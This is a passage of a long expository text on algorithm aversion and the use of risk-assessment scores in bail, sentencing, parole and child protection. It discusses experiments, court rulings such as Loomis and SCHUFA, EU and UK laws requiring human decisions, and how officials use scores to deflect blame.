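Grove and Meehl had little direct evidence about why people reject formulas. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested one possible cause in five experiments with 2,367 people. The researchers suspected that people forgive a person's mistakes more easily than a formula's. A driver who picks a slow route will usually trust her own judgment again the next day, but she may stop trusting a satnav that makes the same mistake.

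In the first experiment, 361 people acted as a business school's admissions officer. They read facts about real former applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and forecast how each had ranked among his or her classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same facts. Dietvorst and colleagues randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the right answer after each. Another saw the model's forecasts and the right answers, a third did both, and the last had no practice. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more applicants, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the right answer.

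The model was more accurate than the people in all five experiments. But people who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even when they had just seen it outperform them. Pride cannot fully explain this, because in one experiment the alternative to the model was another participant's forecasts, and seeing the model make mistakes still made people less likely to choose it.

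This result complicates Grove and Meehl's emphasis on education. The obvious way to educate a parole board is to show it how a formula's forecasts turned out, but any honest demonstration will include many mistakes. About one in five of the prisoners in Dorsey's score band failed. A board that saw those failures might trust the checklist less, even if the board's own forecasts were worse.

But people do not start out hostile to formulas. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point out that the participants in Dietvorst's experiments who had seen no forecasts chose the model more often than the human. In their own first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice, and guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound less than the true weight. Some participants read that the advice came from an algorithm, and others read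 that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged those guesses.

Logg and colleagues measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

On average, participants moved their guesses 45% of the way toward the advice when it came from an algorithm and 30% when the same advice came from people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds and then saw advice of 163 would therefore go up to 152 for the algorithm but only 149 for other people. Participants showed the same preference when they forecast the chart positions of songs and when they predicted whom a stranger would find attractive. When asked to predict the result of the attraction experiment, other researchers in the field expected people to prefer human advice.

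These findings are evidence against the fifth of Grove and Meehl's causes, a general dislike of clever machines. They give more support to pride as an explanation. People's preference for the algorithm weakened when they had to choose between its estimate and their own. It also varied with experience. In the last experiment, 70 national security professionals who regularly made forecasts gave less weight to an algorithm's advice than 301 lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

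Judges who use risk scores meet the conditions under which these experiments found the least trust in formulas. They forecast for a living, compare the score with their own view, and see some of its mistakes. But the experiments involved small sums of money, not decisions to jail people, and one finding from the bail research doesn't fit. Because of selective labels, the only mistakes judges can see are releases that went wrong. If seeing mistakes were the main reason for overrides, judges should distrust a tool most when it recommends release. In the mid-Atlantic city, however, they rejected recommendations to detain far more often than recommendations to release.

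An agency may be able to reduce aversion to a formula by giving officials a little control over it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. This suggests that an official who would refuse to be bound by a score might accept a rule that let her adjust it by a point. Any adjustment could make the forecast worse, but keeping adjustments small would limit the damage.

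### Judges who ignored Pennsylvania's instrument

Many Pennsylvania judges barely noticed the state's sentencing formula, a possibility that laboratory experiments leave out. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 criminal judges and other court officials about the formula. The judges routinely ignored it and called it "useless", "boring" and "a waste of time". Some did not know that their courts were supposed to be using it, and one did not know how its recommendation would arrive.

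Some of the judges' objections match Grove and Meehl's list. One judge worried that a formula would take away the ability to see the humanity of the people in court, and another said, "I was elected to be a judge, not a robot." Many thought an experienced judge would do better than the tool. But Pruss found that these were secondary reasons. Even judges who described themselves as cheerleaders for risk tools did not find this one useful, and most wanted more data at sentencing. Over half asked for information such as which programmes work best for people whose crimes involve drugs.

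The main problem was that judges got almost no information from the instrument. It showed no risk score and only suggested that they order more information about some defendants, usually a background report. In many counties these reports contained little that a judge couldn't learn by talking to the defendant, and in others they already included a different risk score. A report could also take 60 days. One judge refused to leave a defendant in jail for eight more weeks "because some computer program said so". This was a sensible objection to a delay that could be longer than the sentence, rather than hostility to computers.

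Grove and Meehl had imagined a formula putting the people who write sentencing reports out of work. In the Pennsylvania interviews, the probation officers who usually write these reports feared instead that the instrument would require them to write many more. An advisory tool adds a step to a case without removing any, so it threatens few jobs. However, Pruss describes a related fear in studies of police officers, prosecutors and judges elsewhere, who worried that managers would use the new technology to monitor their work and limit their discretion.

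Twenty-three interviews cannot show how common each attitude is. Pruss favours abolishing risk tools and prepared her questions with a group that campaigns against life imprisonment. But the state sentencing commission's early data also showed that the instrument had no effect.

Pretrial officers, like judges, can set a risk tool aside. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work in or around pretrial services, 48 in Virginia. Pretrial officers there interview defendants in jail, fill in the risk tool and pass its recommendation to the judge. State guidelines limit formal overrides to 15 percent of cases. Some officers get round the limit by writing comments that point the judge towards a different decision. One officer told Riley about going back to "play with" the answers on work and drug use when a defendant was close to the line, to see whether the recommendation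 changed.

The officers' motives varied. One thought staff should leave the tool alone because it worked best when applied faithfully. Another recommended jail for homeless people who used heroin every day because she expected them to end up back in jail or dead, whereas the tool counts only missed court dates and new arrests. Others feared blame if a released person committed a terrible crime. Officers also sometimes read the rules differently, as when two in the same office disagreed about whether a defendant had to work 20 or 30 hours a week to count as employed. Official override rates therefore understate how much discretion remains, because the judge has no reason to question a score that an officer has altered by changing an answer.

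### Opposition outside the courts

Pennsylvania's instrument was so uninformative partly because years of critical testimony had led the commission to remove its most disputed features, including the risk scores that judges would have seen. The judges were therefore indifferent to it partly because other people had distrusted it. Pruss reports that some activists still consider the result a victory, because a harmless tool is better than a harmful one. She disagrees, because the state can now present the tool as a reform even though it has changed nothing.

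In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 56 percent of U.S. adults said it was unacceptable to use an automated risk score to help decide who gets parole, and 42 percent said it was acceptable. The score would only have assisted the decision, so many people objected even to advisory use. But Pew did not ask respondents to compare the score with a parole board's unaided forecasts, and attitudes may have changed since AI systems became part of everyday life.

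Some former supporters have also changed their minds. The Pretrial Justice Institute, which campaigns for bail reform, spent years promoting risk tools as a replacement for cash bail. In February 2020 it withdrew its support because the tools depend on data that reflect racial inequality in policing and the courts, a concern already familiar from the dispute over COMPAS. It still opposed cash bail, so its objection was to the formulas themselves.

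The largest public test came in November 2020, when Californians voted on a 2018 law that would have abolished cash bail and made risk assessment central to pretrial release. Most people arrested for misdemeanours would have gone home without an assessment, and courts would have sorted the rest by their risk of missing court or committing a new crime. Judges could have kept some people in jail until trial without the option of paying for release. The bail industry had gathered enough signatures to suspend the law and force the referendum, Proposition 25. About 56 percent of voters rejected the law, which kept cash bail in place.

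The law's opponents fought it for different reasons. Bail companies would have lost their business in the state and would have had the same reason to fight a law that replaced bail with judges' unaided opinions, so their campaign is not evidence of aversion to formulas. Human Rights Watch, which also opposed cash bail, objected to the tools, which it considered racially biased, and to the wider power to detain people before trial. A law could include the tools without the wider detention power, or the reverse. Kentucky releases some defendants automatically but detains none automatically, and a legislature could expand detention without using scores.

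The vote does not show how many Californians shared each objection, or how many feared that ending bail would put dangerous people on the street. Judges would have kept the final say over detention under the new law, so voters were not choosing between a judge and a formula. Many California courts already used risk scores as advice, and they could keep doing so after the law failed.

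## Laws that require an individual decision by a human

Many laws seem to require that a person make decisions about people, so a court might not be free to let a formula decide even if it trusted the formula completely. Such laws can contain three separate requirements. If Carl Dorsey's parole board refused to release him, he might complain that it had ignored his own circumstances, that it had given no reasons he could dispute, or that no human had made the decision. Courts have seldom had to say which requirement matters, because an official who studies the file, explains the decision and signs the order meets all three, but a machine could meet some and not others.

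### Attention to the individual

An individualized decision is one that the law requires to be based on the particular person's circumstances. The strictest American rule of this kind concerns the death penalty. In 1972 the U.S. Supreme Court condemned letting juries choose whom to execute without any standards. North Carolina responded by making death the automatic sentence for first-degree murder. The Court rejected that too, by five votes to four, in *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976).

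The lead opinion objected that the law ignored each defendant's character and record and the details of the crime, and so treated people as "members of a faceless, undifferentiated mass". It also doubted that the law had removed discretion. Under earlier mandatory laws, juries that did not want a defendant to die had often refused to convict, even when the defendant was plainly guilty of first-degree murder. They exercised their discretion through the verdict instead of the sentence, much as some of Virginia's pretrial officers exercise theirs through the answers they enter in the risk tool. In dissent, Justice Rehnquist pointed out that a state that let juries choose the sentence could lawfully execute an identical defendant on identical evidence.

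A risk score distinguishes between people far more finely than North Carolina's law did, but a score based on a fixed checklist ignores any fact that is not on the list. Under *Lockett v. Ohio* (1978), the sentencer in a capital case must be free to consider anything about the defendant's character or record that the defence offers as a reason for a lesser sentence, and no checklist could meet that requirement. A system that could read and weigh whatever the defence submitted might meet it as worded, although the justices had only judges and juries in mind.

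This constitutional rule covers little besides the death penalty. The lead opinion in *Woodson* called individual sentencing in other cases "simply enlightened policy rather than a constitutional imperative". In *Harmelin v. Michigan* (1991), the Court upheld an automatic sentence of life without parole for possessing 672 grams of cocaine. *Miller v. Alabama* (2012) barred automatic sentences of life without parole for people who were under 18 at the time of the crime. For most adults, a legislature can still require a fixed prison term regardless of the person's circumstances.

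State courts have still had to consider whether risk scores conflict with their tradition of individual sentencing. In *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010), a 20-year-old with a long record had pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property and been sentenced to six years, two of them suspended. At the hearing, the judge mentioned his high score on the LSI-R, a risk questionnaire that a probation officer fills in. A lower Indiana court had said in an earlier case that such scores undercut a judge's duty to craft an individual sentence. The Indiana Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that more information about an offender helps a judge fit the sentence to him.

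The court quoted research showing that actuarial tools predict risk more accurately than officers' judgment, yet it allowed scores only as a supplement to other evidence. A judge may use them when deciding whether to suspend a sentence, how to design probation or what treatment to order, but not to set the length of the sentence. The score itself counts as neither an aggravating nor a mitigating circumstance. The rule against treating a low score as mitigating mattered in *J.S. v. State* (2010), which the court decided the same day. According to the Indiana Office of Court Services' summary, the defendant argued that the judge should have treated his relatively low score as a reason for leniency.

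One of the court's reasons for these limits was that the LSI-R includes a probation officer's opinions on matters such as attitude and family life, which the judge might see differently. Another was that, according to its manual, the tool was not designed to establish "the just penalty". The court did not justify the limits by claiming that judges forecast better. More accurate scores would not address the second reason, because the scores do not measure what penalty is just.

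### What *Loomis* allowed and forbade

Six years later, in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin considered the use of COMPAS in sentencing. Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high on all three risk scales. The sentencing judge mentioned the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history under supervision, ruled out probation, and imposed six years in prison followed by five under supervision. Loomis argued that the use of the scores had violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure.

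He lost, but the court set limits on how judges may use COMPAS at sentencing.

| A judge may use the score as one factor in | A judge may not use the score to |
|---|---|
| Diverting low-risk offenders from prison to another sentence | Determine whether an offender goes to prison |
| Assessing whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community | Settle by itself whether an offender can live safely under supervision |
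| Setting the conditions of probation and supervision, and responses to violations | Determine how severe the sentence is |

The judge must also explain what other factors independently support the sentence. And any pre-sentence report that contains a COMPAS score must list these limits and give five warnings:

- The developer treats the method as a trade secret.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not a particular high-risk individual.
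- Some studies have asked whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- It compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet checked it on Wisconsin's population.
- Its makers designed it for the corrections department, not for sentencing.

The top row of the table is hard to apply, because a judge who diverts an offender from prison for a low score has used the score to determine whether he goes to prison. The court may have meant that a score can keep someone out of prison but not put him there. But if a judge considers ten burglars for prison and diverts the four with low scores, the other six go to prison partly because their scores were higher. The law professor Christopher Slobogin told ProPublica that he expected a high score to make a minimum sentence much less likely, other things being equal, whatever the instructions said (*State High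 Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, Urban Milwaukee).

An appeal court cannot easily tell whether a judge has made the individual decision the law requires. The judge who sentenced Loomis said later that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court of Wisconsin concluded that he had given it "little or no weight". Indiana's Supreme Court upheld Malenchik's sentence on similar grounds. A sentence is therefore safest on appeal when the score did not affect it, or when the judge can later say so.

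The Wisconsin court wrote that if COMPAS were the deciding factor, a defendant could question whether he had received an individualized sentence, because the tool relies on data about groups. This is a weak argument about forecasting, because a judge's forecast also draws on experience with other people. It is stronger as an argument about punishment, because a sentence also has to serve deterrence and retribution, as the court noted.

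### Reasons that a person can challenge

Due process also limits the use of secret information. In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court set aside a death sentence because the judge had relied partly on a report that the defence had not fully seen. Loomis compared COMPAS to that report because the developer of COMPAS would not reveal how it weighed his answers. The Wisconsin court found the comparison imperfect because Loomis had the same report as the judge. It included 21 questions and answers about his history, such as a count of 12 earlier arrests, and he could have corrected any wrong answers. But he could not argue that the formula gave arrests too much weight, because he did not know how much weight it gave them.

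European courts have required fuller explanations of automated decisions. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that she was entitled to an explanation. According to its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company responsible for the assessment must describe the procedure "actually applied" so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because few people could understand it. It might help to tell her how different data would have changed the result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much she may see.

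A simple formula can easily meet this standard. The 1974 checklist gave Dorsey 6 points. He would have scored 9, which was in the best risk band, if he had never used heroin, had held a steady job before his arrest and had planned to live with a wife. His examiner could not say so precisely what would have changed her mind. She might also have been mistaken about her own reasons, as the judges in the 1975 bail study seemed to be. A complicated model is harder to explain, and a fluent account of its reasoning would be enough only if it described what had produced the result.

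People may also want to challenge whether a tool works at all. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving two life sentences in Canada, objected to five tools that the prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending, because their developers had tested them mainly on non-Indigenous people. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled by seven to two that the prison service had broken a statute requiring it to take "all reasonable steps" to keep its information about offenders accurate. The service had known about the concern for years and had done no research to settle it.

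The court rejected Ewert's constitutional claims because he had not proved that the tools overestimated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners. Two judges thought the statute covered only facts such as a prisoner's age and record, and that the service had to record test scores correctly but did not have to prove that the tests worked. The majority reasoned that these tools are useful because researchers can validate them, so the prison service should have checked that they were accurate. It declared that the service had failed in this duty, which the service could meet with a properly tested machine. Nobody in the case asked for similar research on the unaided judgment of prison staff.

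When a person makes a decision, courts usually examine its reasoning rather than its accuracy. *"Considerable Caution" in Approaching Unproven Allegations and Drill Music* (2026), on the Administrative Court Blog, describes one example, an English High Court ruling of 8 October 2026. Siratillah Ford was out of prison on licence after a firearms sentence when police arrested him on suspicion of kidnapping. The main link between him and the kidnapping was a car registered to his siblings. A traffic camera had photographed the driver, whose skin was darker than Ford's. The authorities sent Ford back to prison, and in January 2025 the Parole Board decided that he had probably been involved and refused to release him.

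The judge called the panel's reasoning on this point "very unsatisfactory" and quashed the refusal. Ford's lawyers had argued that the panel gave too little weight to evidence in his favour, including his continued attendance at probation appointments, and that it inferred gang links from his music without support. The court held that weak steps in the reasoning can together make a decision irrational. The ruling did not depend on a forecast of whether Ford would offend again. Challenges of this kind rarely succeed.

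Using a formula would have avoided the misreading of Ford's music, but it might have led to a different mistake. A formula that counted every arrest on licence against a prisoner would have counted this one, whoever was driving the car. Even if its weights were right on average, Ford would have had good reason to complain. Someone would first have to decide whether the arrest reflected on him, but a formula could then use that finding. The need to examine disputed evidence therefore does not by itself require a person to make the final decision.

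### A human who decides

Some laws require a human to decide individual cases, a requirement no machine can meet, however accurate it is. The most explicit is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, when the person explicitly consents, or when EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. Even then, the person can normally ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the result. An explanatory passage in the regulation adds that such decisions should not concern a child.

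An agency might try to avoid Article 22 by having a person sign off on each score. The CJEU addressed a version of this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a lender then refused her a loan. SCHUFA would not reveal how it weighed her data, and argued that it only supplied information while lenders made the decisions. The CJEU ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman could not get an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would not count as having made a decision and the lender would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

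The ruling depended on how lenders behaved. A German court had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan, and a Verfassungsblog commentary (2023) points out that the score counted as a decision because of this finding. The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city rejected more than half of their tool's recommendations to detain, so a European court would be unlikely to treat those recommendations as decisions. Allegheny's high-risk label is a harder case, because supervisors there overrode about a quarter of the investigations it triggered.

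As a tool becomes more accurate, officials have more reason to follow it every time, but under this test, doing so makes a court more likely to conclude that the tool is determining the outcome. An agency whose staff often override the score is in a safer legal position, even if the overrides make its decisions worse.

The GDPR does not cover police, prosecutors or prisons. A separate EU directive has a similar rule for them, and it also lets national law authorise automated decisions if the person affected can obtain human intervention. Under both laws, then, a legislature could allow initial decisions based on a score alone, with a person reviewing the result on request.

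The European Commission has proposed amending Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, criticised the plan as a move away from a general ban on automated decisions. The digital-rights network EDRi wrote in March 2026 that member states' first compromise text appeared to have dropped the change to the article's structure (*Assessment of the first draft*). Member states agreed their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The existing article still applies, as the final text has yet to be negotiated (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

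The EU's AI Act instead requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include many systems that criminal-justice bodies use to assess the risk of reoffending, and some that help judges interpret facts and law. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. For courts, the preamble says that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". A hand-scored checklist like the one used for Dorsey would probably not count as AI under the Act, although a board could follow it as closely as an AI system's output.

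Most of these oversight duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation, which the law firm Cooley describes, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new date for this group of systems as 2 December 2027. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the delay covers law-enforcement systems. A related ban on using AI systems to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, that a person will commit a crime has applied since February 2025.

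Britain has loosened its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data-protection changes took effect in February 2026, replaced the general ban with safeguards. Organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically if they tell the person affected and let them respond, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The Act made parallel changes for criminal-justice bodies. It also defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", so approving every output without thinking should not count as involvement.

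Virginia's House Bill 1642 of 2025 requires the responsible official, not an AI tool, to make every decision about pretrial release, prosecution, sentencing, probation and parole. Courts and agencies may still use AI tools for recommendations, and defendants may challenge that use. The law does not require the official to be more accurate than the tool or to show that human involvement improves the result.

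### Can the required human correct the machine?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, examined 41 policies of this kind from around the world. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some stress that officials may override the algorithm, and some require the human contribution to be meaningful. Green argues that all of them mistakenly rely on people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which research suggests they often cannot do. The studies of bail judges' overrides support his argument.

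He also argues that oversight rules can do harm by making a bad tool seem acceptable. An agency can defend a biased or unreliable tool by saying that a person always has the final say, then blame that person when something goes wrong. *Loomis* fits this description fairly well. The Wisconsin court faced doubts about whether COMPAS was valid in Wisconsin, whether it was fair to minorities and how it worked. It told judges to bear these doubts in mind instead of excluding the scores until someone had resolved them. A judge who reads that a tool may overstate the risk posed by minority defendants still does not know whether it has done so for the defendant before her, or by how much.

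One reply is that people can correct machines under the right conditions. Allegheny's call workers often acted sensibly when a fault produced wrong scores, and the Colorado teams knew of an allegation that their score did not include. To create such conditions, a law could require agencies to give officials independent information and enough time to use it. The AI Act partly does this by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. But training does not guarantee that someone will catch errors, and an agency can comply without measuring whether its staff do.

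Another reply is that correcting errors is only one reason for involving a person. Crootof, Kaminski and Price, in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), list others, such as explaining a decision, treating the person with dignity and slowing down a process that moves too fast. Green's evidence about accuracy does not refute these reasons, but it makes it important for a law to specify which purpose the official serves, because listening to a family requires different skills and hours from finding faults in a score.

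A right to human intervention on request, like the one in Article 22, may also work better than a rule that someone must approve every case. An official who approves 80 scores a day has little reason to suspect any particular one. If Ford could tell a reviewer that he was not the driver and point to the photograph, the reviewer would have a specific fact to check. But many people will not request a review, especially if they are in jail, have no lawyer or do not know that a score affected them.

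Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works before adopting it. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. The Dane County trial, which found no detectable benefit from showing commissioners the score, is the kind of evidence he has in mind. His proposal might lead an agency to reject a tool, or to drop a form of human review that makes decisions worse. Laws like Virginia's would let the agency reject the tool but not drop the review.

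### Does the law cause the reliance on humans?

In the United States, the order of events suggests that laws requiring a human decision mostly describe an arrangement that already existed, rather than being the reason people still decide. The Illinois parole board was free to ignore its actuaries' reports in the 1930s, long before the Indiana and Wisconsin supreme courts ruled on risk scores in Malenchik and Loomis. Judges in both states were already treating scores as advice when the defendants appealed. Both courts also took their limits on the use of scores largely from existing guidance. Indiana's court quoted the LSI-R manual, and Wisconsin's adopted a warning that the corrections department had already printed in Loomis's report.

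Officials have also made little use of the freedom the law gives them. The Constitution lets legislatures fix most prison terms in advance, so *Woodson* cannot explain why so few of them have let a risk score settle a release decision. Kentucky releases some defendants without a judge's decision, and other states could try something similar. The legal limits are less clear when a score counts against someone, and Louisiana's parole rule has faced a constitutional challenge. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case in 2017, leaving open how much weight a sentencing judge may give a score.

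Sometimes, though, the law alone has kept or restored discretion. Federal sentencing guidelines bound judges for just over 17 years, until the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Booker* (2005) that they violated the right to a jury trial by requiring judges to raise sentences based on facts that no jury had found. The Court could have required juries to find those facts, but it made the guidelines advisory instead. Judges regained their discretion because of the right to a jury trial, not because of evidence that they sentenced better without binding guidelines. In child protection, the Colorado county in Grimon and Mills's trial could not legally have based decisions on its score alone, whatever the results.

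How long such barriers last depends on the kind of law. Britain rewrote its rule on automated decisions with an ordinary Act of Parliament, and the EU moved the start of its oversight duties by 16 months within days of the original deadline. Amending the U.S. Constitution takes two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states. No single parliament can rewrite the European Convention on Human Rights, which gives anyone in detention the right to have a court rule on whether the detention is lawful. Their drafters had no reason to say whether a court must consist of people, so judges would have to decide whether they themselves could be replaced.

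Even an ordinary statute can remain in force after the conditions that produced it are gone. Virginia's 2025 law changed little in judges' daily work because they could already reject the recommendations of the state's sentencing worksheet. The law would matter more if a future tool proved much better than judges. Legislators who wanted the tool to decide would first have to repeal the law and argue in public that a machine should be allowed to send people to prison.

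## How human decision-makers absorb blame

If a Virginia judge releases a man who then kills someone, reporters can print the judge's name and state legislators can refuse to reappoint her, but nobody can do either to a formula. A law that leaves the decision to a person ensures that someone will have to answer for it, which may be one reason politicians like such laws. But the officials, who will have to answer for the decision anyway, may welcome a score that lets them share the blame.

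### Mistakes that make the news

*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) draws on interviews with 27 judges who ran pretrial hearings in four large American courts. One described the "worst nightmare" of releasing someone on a low bond who then hurts somebody. Judges in another county talked about a newspaper rule of avoiding any decision today that could put them in the paper tomorrow. Esthappan found no similar public scrutiny of judges who jailed people needlessly. Selective labels explain much of the difference, because the family of a man jailed needlessly can't prove that he would have turned up for his trial.

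Suppose an official cares only about avoiding blame. Let p be the risk that a person will fail if released, F the blame she gets for a release that goes wrong, and D the blame she gets for detaining someone who would have succeeded. If she releases him, her expected blame is p × F. If she detains him, it is (1 − p) × D. Releasing him is safer for her when:

p < D / (D + F)

This has the same form as the threshold for a parole board that weighs the harm of its two possible mistakes, but here the official weighs only the harm to herself.

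| Situation | Blame for a bad release, as a multiple of blame for needless detention | She releases people with a risk below |
|---|---|---|
| No score | 9 | 10% |
| A favourable score halves the blame for a bad release | 4.5 | 18% |
| An unfavourable score doubles it | 18 | 5% |

A defendant with a 15 percent risk is released only if the official can point to a favourable score, even if she learns nothing new about him from it. Carl Dorsey, whose risk is about 21 percent, is detained in all three situations. If the public thought a bad release was only three times as harmful as a needless detention, the right cut-off would be 25 percent and he would be released.

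Real judges accept more risk than this. About a third of the people New York City's judges released missed court or were arrested again, so the judges' cut-off must have been far above a 10 percent risk. Part of the reason is probably that a missed hearing seldom makes the news. Most failures bring judges very little blame, and only a few violent ones bring a great deal. A judge who worried about blame would therefore pay more attention to how violent the current charge looked than to the overall risk. New York's judges did give the current charge too much weight, though they may have thought it predicted more than it does.

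Child-protection agencies get blamed both for leaving children in danger and for removing them from their parents needlessly. In 2008, after an outcry over the death of Peter Connelly, a London toddler whom social workers had visited many times, Britain's secretary of state for children ordered the removal of the local director of children's services. The Court of Appeal later ruled that he had acted unlawfully because she had not been given a fair chance to answer the criticism. Two decades earlier, in Cleveland in north-east England, the authorities took dozens of children from their parents after disputed diagnoses of sexual abuse. Most of the children went home, and a public inquiry criticised the professionals.

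When the blame for removing a child unnecessarily is closer to the blame for leaving a child in danger, an official needs to see a higher risk of harm before removal is the safer choice for her, and she can no longer protect herself by always choosing it. But this applies mainly to removals. Call screeners at the hotline rarely get into trouble for an investigation that finds nothing, so they still have more reason to send a case for investigation than to close it.

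### Scores as cover

In *The Blame Game* (2011), the political scientist Christopher Hood describes how officials avoid blame. They can argue about what happened, hand responsibility to another body, or work in ways that leave less to blame them for. For example, an official who follows a fixed procedure can say that she applied the rules if her decision turns out badly.

Some judges admit using risk scores to deflect blame. One told Esthappan that he sometimes cites the score to justify setting a bond when a victim wants the defendant locked up. In the court Esthappan observed, judges often began by saying that a "statistically validated risk assessment" guided their decisions. When a score was inconvenient, they said "despite the risk score" and gave their own view of the case.

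One judge routinely dismissed scores she thought were too high, such as the score of a 62-year-old with a tenth of a gram of crack and a long record. Months later, Esthappan watched her interrupt a defence lawyer who was citing a low score and order the defendant's detention, because the battery charge involved a gun with an extended magazine. Either decision might have been sensible, but a judge who can cite the score only when she agrees with it gains some protection from blame and keeps all her discretion.

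Esthappan concludes that judges used scores mainly to justify harsh decisions, although the judge who most plainly admitted using a score as justification was defending a lenient one. The study did not measure how scores changed the decisions, so it can't show which use is more common.

The rise in lenient bail after Kentucky's 2011 recommendation is better evidence that protection from blame can make judges more lenient. The state recommended lenient bail in 90 percent of the cases Albright analysed, whereas judges had been setting it in only 32 percent. Even after the rise, judges set lenient bail much less often than the state recommended, and they could override the recommendation by saying something as brief as "flight risk" to the pretrial officer on the phone.

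A score can also make leniency more dangerous for an official by giving critics evidence against the decision. Albright describes how Milwaukee's district attorney faced calls for his removal over a low bail for a man who went on to kill. Critics complained in part that the bail did not match the man's risk assessment.

If judges worry about blame, they should be more likely to follow recommendations to detain when voters are watching. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang tested this in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) by studying judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow the algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. The rate of pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so the extra caution did little for public safety.

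### Does the public blame officials less?

The legal scholar Harry Surden has argued that judges have good reason to follow a score, because if they release someone despite a high score and the person commits a crime, critics can find the score in the record. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) tested whether the public reacts this way.

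In one experiment, about 2,800 Americans read a scenario in which a judge gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian in another drunk-driving crash. In one version, the judge decided alone. In the others, an algorithm, an experienced probation officer or both gave advice. The advice was either probation, which the judge followed, or prison, which the judge rejected. Participants rated the judge's blame on a scale from 1 to 10.

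Participants blamed a judge who followed the algorithm about 0.8 of a point more than a judge who decided alone, and a judge who defied it about half a point more. The difference between following and defying could easily be due to chance, and a probation officer's advice had much the same effect as the algorithm's. Participants also blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but this did not reduce the blame they gave the judge. The advice did not change how likely they were to vote for the judge.

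In a second experiment, with 1,423 people, the increases were smaller and no longer statistically significant. The safest conclusion is that the algorithm made little difference either way to how much people blamed the judge.

That average covers participants who responded differently. When the judge defied the algorithm, participants who trusted experts most blamed the judge about 33 percent more than those who trusted experts least. When the judge followed it, some participants seemed to feel that the judge had failed to do the job. One comment about judges was that "they hold the office". Ozer and colleagues estimate that this feeling accounted for about two thirds of the extra blame for following the algorithm, but they warn that the estimate is fragile.

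*The algorithm let them do it the algorithm helped them do it* reports a different result for decisions that looked biased, in courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare. Participants held a person less responsible for such a decision when an AI system had contributed to it, and about as responsible as when a human adviser had. Both findings could be right, because observers can easily attribute a bias to the algorithm, whereas a judge who frees a drunk driver has plainly made a choice. An algorithm did not protect the decision-maker noticeably better than a human adviser did in either set of experiments.

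Making a tool explainable may not change how people assign blame. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) found that people blamed an AI system, its developers and its users just as much whether or not the system was explainable. People blamed designers and users more when the outcome seemed unfair or harmful.

The judge in the drunk-driving experiments always released the defendant, so the experiments did not test whether a score protects a judge from blame for jailing someone needlessly. Judges also act on the blame they expect, which may come from a newspaper or an election opponent rather than a representative sample of the public. Kentucky's judges may have thought the recommendation gave them more protection than it did.

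### Who answered when systems failed

An official can also be blamed for a system she barely controls. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the nearest human in an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone collapses to protect the people inside, that person takes the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

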